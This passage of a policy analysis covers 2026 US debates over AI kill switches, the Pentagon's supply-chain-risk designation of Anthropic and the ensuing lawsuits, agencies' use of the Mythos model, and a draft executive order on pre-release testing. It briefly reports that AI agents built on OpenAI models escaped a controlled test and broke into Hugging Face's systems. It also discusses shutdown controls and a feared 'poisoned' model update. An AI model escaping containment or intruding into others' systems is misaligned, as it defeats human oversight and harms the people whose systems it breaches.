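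Controls built into chips could stop stolen or published copies of a model as well as hosted ones, because a large model needs specialised processors whoever runs it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a version in which each advanced AI chip would stop working without a valid "operating license".

Aguirre argues for hardware controls because he thinks software safeguards alone won't be enough for much more capable systems. He calls the hardware "entirely feasible" because AI chips already contain security features like the ones that let people shut down an iPhone remotely. He says the institute has built prototypes, so Nvidia's developers could surely do the same at scale and make each new generation of chips more robust. He does not describe the prototypes or how they performed in his statement. The iPhone comparison works for a stolen chip,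 but less well for one that a foreign government has bought legally and wants to keep running.

The 2024 proposal was more cautious. Scribner reports that the think tank considered existing versions of the technology too weak against sophisticated tampering. It also thought that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips contained the mechanism. The scheme would not cover chips already in use without the mechanism, or small models that can run on ordinary computers. A chip that loses its licence stops all its work, including anything a hospital or bank was running on it. The scheme could not have been ready in time to help with Mythos.

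### The sceptics

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, one of several critics of the kill switch idea, thinks the debate misunderstands the technology. Giella quotes him as telling NBC News that people can still shut AI systems down, and that talk of a switch "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". He would prefer mandatory monitoring. His objection to inventing a special device is reasonable, because companies can already turn off the systems they host, but it doesn't settle whether an official should be able to make them do it.

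Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left the most important questions "dangerously unclear": who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Trump's answer in April settled none of these. The difficulty is practical as well as legal, because by late 2026 many businesses had built a handful of models into their daily work, and an official who shut one down by mistake could cause the kind of disruption that a kill switch is supposed to prevent.

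In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did. Paul worries about how far the requirement would extend. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him as asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused, saying that another study could mean more delay.

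Paul's example is a problem for a loosely drafted bill, and Congress could fix it by defining which systems the rule covers. It is harder to settle who decides when to use the switch, and the bills in Congress differ on this. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the government order the use of the switch.

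### A shutdown power on paper

Lieu and Moran's bill is the clearest written proposal for a federal shutdown power. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm.

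Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency order could cost ten times as much.

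These thresholds would exempt Paul's doctors, but they might also have excluded Mythos from the shutdown power. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so the model had earned nothing the year before. Unless regulators counted the whole Claude family as one system, the power would not have applied to Mythos in the weeks when officials were most worried about it.

The event that prompted the bill shows another gap in it. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and this breach began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

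Through December 2026, no federal policy created anything comparable to a power to switch off a model. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out compulsory licensing. The government came closest later that month, when it used export controls to restrict models that Anthropic had already released.

California acted before the federal government did. *Gavin Newsom Mandates AI 'Kill Switch' While Bashing Trump* (Charles, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom mandated an AI kill switch in September while criticising Trump's inaction. The state mandate is awkward for an administration that had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

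### Trump's later remarks

Trump returned to the idea of a kill switch in early September, after several Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity. He said that people would "always have something to stop them" and added, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Scribner took this as a hint at kill-switch technology. Trump seems to have been picturing a robot with an off-switch, which is very different from software that many customers use over the internet.

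Trump had agreed in April that there should be a kill switch, but his other remarks in September proposed no mechanism for controlling AI. On September 13, PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but offered no specifics, and that he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. Soon afterwards he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Associated Press' *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026).

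Vice President JD Vance told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg the government to regulate them, and likened it to a Trojan horse. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted Trump to bring everyone together at the White House and settle the matter there, without Congress taking the lead.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These measures check a company's conduct but don't let anyone outside the company turn a model off. The accord left open turning the steps into law "over time". When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think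 it's morally binding, yeah" (Roll Call, *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon*, 2026).

At the end of November, Lieu and Moran's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in January. That would send Trump a kill-switch bill while Republicans still controlled both houses. Trump had said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

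## The government's dealings with Anthropic and its own use of the model

About six weeks before Trump agreed that AI agents should have a kill switch, Pentagon officials feared that Anthropic would alter or disable its Claude models during a military operation. They labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of military systems, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. By mid-April, agencies were asking the White House for access to Mythos.

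### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already a large customer of Anthropic's. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down. She drew on three months of emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

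Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

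Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote the existing rules. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent the surveillance he was worried about.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the two restrictions would have limited the military little. Officials objected mainly to a supplier making the final decision. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

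Officials also had the more practical complaint that the two forbidden categories were too vague. A commander could find out during an operation that the supplier read the contract differently. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them for an exception in real time. Anthropic seems to have meant this as a concession, but Michael took it as claiming the right to approve military operations. The Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

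### The designation

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied conflicting views of Claude, as too dangerous for the military to use and as too important to do without.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

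Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and instructions circulated at the State Department to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On March 2 Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of the company's products, and five weeks later he advised bank chiefs to take Mythos seriously.

Michael gave the formal justification after the announcement, in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a war, and that the department would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

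Hegseth relied on two laws that define the risk differently. Congress passed one after a 2010 report on foreign threats to military technology. It covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation of information technology by "any person". Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on March 9 Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

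### The two lawsuits

In California, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the older law on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But they gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during an active conflict. They called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After that, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, while civilian agencies were free to deal with it.

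Lin gave her full ruling on August 27 and found for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its original argument. The evidence showed that a Claude model on Pentagon systems does not change after delivery, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company not to do so.

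The reason for the distrust therefore mattered. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that nothing showed which milder measures they had considered. In her view, the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but could not impose a government-wide ban and a boycott on a company that had publicly argued with it.

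Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and there had been a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation abroad. Katsas thought this gave the department good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

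He rejected the retaliation claim because of the timing, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept giving it business. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when he refused the contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she found that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion. She did not reach the question of free speech.

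The evidence before Lin undercuts some of the majority's factual claims. One of the blocked tasks was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation seems to have been a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

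Katsas's argument about motive is stronger. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, so Amodei's statement cannot have been the original reason for it. But the press had already been covering the quarrel for weeks, and a dispute over one contract clause does not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop selling office software to Anthropic.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different laws. Lin had to consider whether Anthropic was an adversary, while the law before Katsas referred to "any person". Anthropic challenged that broad reading on October 13 by asking all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors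 without any evidence of bad motive.

Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The request for a rehearing was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force.

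### The briefings and Hassett's claim

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. These briefings are better established than most later events, because Anthropic submitted evidence of them in court and Judge Lin treated them as undisputed. Anthropic announced the model less than two weeks after her first injunction, while the government was still defending the measures she had suspended.

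Hassett's claim that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out" is harder to support. Anthropic said it was holding the model back to give defenders a head start and because its safeguards were unfinished, and neither reason gave officials a say in the timing.

The two accounts may describe the same conversation. If Anthropic already planned to wait, it could easily have told officials so in a briefing, and Hassett could have taken this as a promise. But Lin mentions no such agreement in describing the briefings and the later talks. Within three weeks, Anthropic was planning to give Mythos to dozens more organisations, and officials were objecting. If the company had promised to wait for the government's approval, the promise evidently did not cover selected customers.

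### How agencies came to use Mythos

Agencies that wanted the model first asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees their spending and management. The office replied by email that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Energy Department and the Treasury help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Neither department had much reason to care about Anthropic's rules on autonomous weapons.

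The officials who spoke to Axios, all anonymously, disagreed about the company. One said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another accepted that the government had to evaluate every leading model, but accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

On Friday, April 17, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent joined them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, published around the time of the meeting, a Trump adviser said complaints about the feud had pushed the matter up to Wiles. Another source said both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings with the company. The White House afterwards called the talks "productive and constructive" and said they had covered "shared approaches and protocols" for handling the technology. Anthropic also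 called them productive. Neither side announced a decision.

Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a second exclusive, cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was already using Mythos. One said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. The NSA did not respond to questions, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Since the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, part of the military was apparently using a new Anthropic model while the department's lawyers argued that the company's models endangered national security.

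This did not necessarily break the Pentagon's rules, because its chief information officer had given all components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But a phase-out is meant to give users time to stop using a company's products, and it hardly explains why a component would adopt Anthropic's newest model.

Axios could not find out what the NSA did with Mythos, though it noted that most organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* (2026), a secondhand summary, says the agency was looking for flaws in Microsoft products and other widely used software. The NSA also spies on foreign systems, so it might keep a flaw for its own use instead of reporting it to the vendor.

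NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the beginning of March, but Lin cited press reports that it too had begun to use Mythos and that the budget office was setting up procedures for other agencies. Her citation does not independently confirm the reports, but the government's lawyers offered no evidence to explain why the government would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Lin treated the collaboration as a sign that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. Anthropic's evidence was that it had given unspecified "government partners" access and was in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model.

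CAISI kept its agreement to test Anthropic's models even though several offices of its parent, the Commerce Department, removed the company's products in early March. Mythos may have been among the unreleased models that CAISI had tested by early May, but the agreement alone does not prove it.

### The objection to more users

By late April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 more. The *Wall Street Journal* was first to report that the White House objected. On April 29 an unnamed administration official confirmed that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* lists two concerns, security and computing power.

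The argument for the expansion was that flaws are spread across far more products than 50 organisations can examine. Companies outside the programme, such as a hospital supplier or a small bank's software vendor, had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in their products. More participants could repair more software before another developer released a model as capable as Mythos.

Each new participant also adds employees and passwords, any of which could let an outsider in. Anthropic had said the week before that it was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Anthropic could close a stolen account once it noticed, but the intruder would keep any exploits already written.

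The objection about computing power had more to do with the government's own interests. Searching for flaws takes a lot of computing because the model goes through the same code repeatedly, and all of Anthropic's customers share a limited supply. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Officials feared that 70 more customers would slow the government's work with Mythos.

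Anthropic denied this. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was holding "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. The spokesperson did not address the security concern in the statement. Without figures for Anthropic's capacity or the government's use, outsiders could not tell who was right about computing power.

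The two concerns also called for different solutions. Anthropic could have addressed the capacity concern by reserving some capacity for government users, however many customers it had. Better checks on who was using the model would have reduced the security risk but not eliminated it.

The official quoted by Bloomberg said only that the administration disagreed with the expansion, though some headlines described the White House as blocking it.

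### Influence without a power to block

No law allowed officials to forbid Anthropic from adding customers, but the company had good reason to listen to them. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm about the February measures, and it estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. Lin had suspended most of the measures, but in April Anthropic could not know how either case would end. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies stopped using its products.

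Anthropic had some leverage too. Agencies wanted a model that only it could supply, which gave the White House a reason to settle the dispute. Officials knew about the company's plans in time to object because it had chosen to brief them early. A developer that told the government nothing and wanted no federal contracts would have been much harder to influence.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, described the wider problem to Axios as "regulating by contract". She said the agency that negotiates a contract gains great power because the contract's terms in effect become policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". By the end of April, the search for exceptions was well under way, and the White House was considering an executive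 action that could cover agencies' use of advanced models and also offer a way out of the dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's leadership showed no sign of wanting one. On April 30, the day after the White House's objection to the expansion became public, Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic".

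## The draft executive order on access to models before release

In the first week of May, the executive action the White House had been considering became a plan for an executive order on frontier models. Officials disagreed about whether to require developers to submit their models for testing. The May draft, which Trump was due to sign on May 21, made submission voluntary.

### The options inside the administration

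On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that the administration might set up a working group of officials and technology executives to design oversight of new models. One proposal included a government review, and White House officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials preferred a system in which the government would see new models first but couldn't stop their release.

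*Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who described three competing positions. Some officials wanted mandatory vetting of all new models, and others wanted to require a review only for companies seeking government contracts. The third option was voluntary access.

Compulsory vetting would have covered every American developer, including any that refused to cooperate. Mitchell cites a poll in which 82% of voters supported requiring early government access to new models, as an earlier draft of the order would have done. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to the president to ask for mandatory testing. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a president can't create a permit system for an industry without a statute authorizing it, and that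 the courts would have blocked such a system immediately.

A contract condition would have avoided much of this problem, because the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys. But the condition would not have affected a developer that didn't want federal business, and the Pentagon could hardly have used it on Anthropic, which it had already excluded.

Voluntary access required the least change. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on May 5 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within days its staff had to remove the announcement from the website without being told why, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

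Officials were also fighting over whether Commerce or the security agencies should do the testing. Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House was considering the intelligence agencies for the job, citing three people familiar with the plans. A government official said part of the aim was to let those agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China knew what the models could do. At least some of the people designing early access therefore wanted it for offense as well as defense.

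### The comparison with drug approval

Hassett made the debate public on May 6, when he told Fox Business that the White House was studying "possibly an executive order" under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process before release. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models would be released once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

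A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has run trials and shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. A similar system for AI would have required developers to prove that their models were safe, and a slow or undecided official could have delayed a release. It would have been far stricter than the reporting duty in Biden's order.

Industry groups objected to the power to withhold approval. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by AI companies, told Politico that a company could lose weeks or months of sales if a competitor got approval first. Vetting models is also technically difficult. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, but people can use the same model to repair a program or to break into it. Rob van der Veer, the chief AI officer of a software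 consultancy, said in Nusca's *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* (2026) that vetting could expose obvious weaknesses but that models would "remain fragile, no matter how much we test them".

The White House began to back down the same evening. Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and that innovators, "not bureaucracy", would lead the safe deployment of new technology. The next day a senior official told Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit". The official said the White House wanted "partnership" with companies, and that only "one or two people" were intent on regulation.

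Hassett said that the order was only under study, but he also clearly described a process that a model would have to pass before release. He later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", which didn't rule out approval by an existing agency.

Sacks, by then an outside adviser, rejected the idea behind the comparison. He told Fox Business that the real problem was Chinese and other foreign models, which an approval process for American models would not address. He expected those foreign models to have advanced cyber abilities within about six months, so he said the country had to "harden our systems". In line with this reasoning, much of the May draft dealt with defending American computers.

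*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) points out a second difference from drug regulation. The FDA is a civilian agency that Congress created. It consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The draft gave the central role in testing to the NSA, which works in secret. It therefore lacked the openness that helps the public trust the FDA's decisions, as well as the FDA's power to refuse approval, which the industry feared.

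### From classified test to general release

Politico appears to have published the draft first, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats nearly all of the draft but shortens the 90-day window to 30 days. Most of what experts wrote about the signed text in June therefore applies to the draft too.

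As a first step, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how capable AI models were in cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Biden's order had set its threshold at a published amount of computing, which a developer could check for itself before training began. A threshold based on ability should better separate dangerous models from merely large ones, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered.

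The director of the NSA would make the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and officials at the Pentagon. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director would set the threshold or decide on each model. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a response from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

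Either job is hard. Vinh Nguyen warns in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone but become a potent weapon once someone connects it to other software. Setting the threshold too high lets dangerous models out untested, while setting it too low overloads the few people able to do the testing.

A developer with a model in training could ask the government whether the model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Agencies and developers would later write the rules that officials would have to follow on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of the company's intellectual property. The draft contained the standard provision that nobody could enforce the order in court, so a company worried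 about leaks would probably have wanted a separate contract.

The draft did not specify what officials should do during those 90 days. A former federal official who had seen it told CyberScoop that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to examine a model without that help (CyberScoop, *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

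Next, the developer and the government would choose the trusted partners together. The partners would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, much as the members of Project Glasswing did with Mythos. Anthropic had picked the first Glasswing members by itself. Under the draft, officials would have helped choose from the start, instead of objecting afterwards as they did in April.

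The draft put general release last and set no rules for it, so the partners might have a model for a week or a year before the public did. Just Security notes that a developer and the government could even agree never to release a model to the public.

### What the 90 days measured

Many reports described the window as a period before public release. On May 20 Axios, working from a summary of the draft, wrote that developers would share models "at least 90 days before public release". *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) put the period at up to 90 days before public release. In the published text, 90 days is a maximum, and the period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be long before the public gets it.

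The two readings would have had different results for Mythos, which Anthropic gave to the Glasswing partners on April 7. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had used the whole window before that date, the government could have had access from January 7, three months before JPMorgan, Microsoft and the other partners. On the common reading, the window is counted back from public release. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos to the public, so there would have been no date to count back from, and the partners could have started on the same day as the government.

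Defenders outside government would therefore have to wait for access. During the window, the NSA could find flaws in widely used products and report them to the vendors, which would benefit the public before any partner had the model. But the draft did not require the NSA to report what it found.

A start on January 7 might not have been possible. Anthropic's staff had spent only several weeks using Mythos to look for flaws before the April announcement, so the model may not have been finished in January. The company could have provided an unfinished version, but tests on it might have understated what the final model could do. It could also have delayed Glasswing or given the government a shorter period, which the words "up to" allowed.

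These delays were the draft's main drawback for developers. The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein accept in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the most detailed analysis of the draft, that a company that takes part would ship later than one that doesn't. They cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. At that rate, the testers would have several models waiting at once, and a company might have its next version ready before the government had finished testing the last. Some in the industry wanted 14 days instead, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

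There are also arguments for a long window. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, says outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions about frontier models in the short time companies gave them. The government also needed time to fix the flaws the model found.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026), which collects reactions to the order, includes Chilson's observation that officials had no deadline for deciding whether a model was covered or for giving their views on the choice of partners. The ninety-day limit therefore did not cover the whole process. A developer could have waited more than ninety days for either answer, although it could always have gone ahead alone.

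### The clearinghouse and the other defences

The rest of the draft was mostly about defending computer systems and drew little opposition. The agencies would have had 30 days for most of this work and 60 days for the model tests and the voluntary framework. If Trump had signed on May 21, the deadlines would have been June 20 and July 20.

The Treasury would have 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would "deconflict" the search for software flaws, meaning it would keep several teams from scanning the same program while other programs went unchecked. It would also confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. The thousands of reports from Mythos had made this sorting more urgent.

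CISA also had 30 days to issue "binding operational directives", compulsory security instructions to civilian federal agencies, to speed up the defence of their systems. It could only offer help to everyone else. By the same deadline, it had to expand federal services that use AI for defence, and make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

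The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the agencies had 60 days to decide what a covered frontier model was, so for the first month CISA would have been arranging access to models that had not yet been defined. Access alone might not have helped much. In deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a set of comments from the Atlantic Council think tank, Safa Shahwan Edwards says that many of these organisations lack the staff to use such models well, and that the order came without matching investment in training.

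The Pentagon and the interagency committee responsible for the most sensitive government systems had the same 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. The Office of Management and Budget had to find out whether any existing grant programmes could pay for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The Office of Personnel Management had 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The draft provided no new money for any of this.

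A separate section told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during a break-in. It named existing federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and covered people who send AI agents to take data unlawfully. It created no new crime, which only Congress can do. Görgen objects that users who misuse a model would face prosecution while the companies that build it would have no duties. That is a fair description of the draft, though breaking into a computer was already illegal, with or without AI.

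### The clause against licensing

To allay the fear that Hassett had raised, the draft stated that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing new models.

The clause meant that no agency could cite this section as its authority for holding a model back. It did not stop Trump or a later president from issuing a different order, or Congress from passing a law. It applied only to its own section, so agencies kept any powers they had under other laws. According to Just Security, the administration gave up very little by including the clause, since it could not lawfully have required a licence by executive order without a statute.

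Critics disagreed about whether the framework would be voluntary in practice. Mowshowitz calls it a de facto licensing requirement, because a company that declined to take part would risk angering a government that can hurt it in other ways. He cites Tillipman, the procurement specialist, who expects participation to become a condition of doing business with the government. If she is right, the contract option from early May could return without appearing in the order. The government's treatment of Anthropic in February had given other developers reason to take that risk seriously.

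Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one. But they point out that without an order, officials would keep getting access through private conversations, on terms that changed from case to case. For example, the White House objected to 70 more Mythos users without any published rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called this situation "opaque and essentially lawless" but still thought the order was a mistake because it would build the machinery for a licensing system.

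### Objections to the design

The draft did not cover what would happen if the tests showed that a model was dangerous. The day before the planned signing, sources told Mitchell that the order would postpone this question. NSA testers could have warned the developer, but the developer could still have released the model. Another article in Just Security calls this the main flaw, because a voluntary system can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

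Supporters answer that the purpose was to give defenders a head start, which doesn't require stopping anyone. If officials learn in January what a model can do, they can protect government systems before others get it in April. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, describes the order as an attempt to create such a window, but doubts that it would be enough, because finding flaws is often the easy part, and school districts and water plants struggle to install patches at all. A head start also helps only against dangers that a patch can fix. Bearman suggests a middle course, in which the framework would at least set clear expectations for how companies should act on the findings before passing a model on.

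The tests covered only cyber abilities and not, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Models that a company keeps for its own use were another gap, because the access period ran up to a model's release to partners and these models had no such release date. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to test them as well, because companies often use their strongest systems internally long before releasing them.

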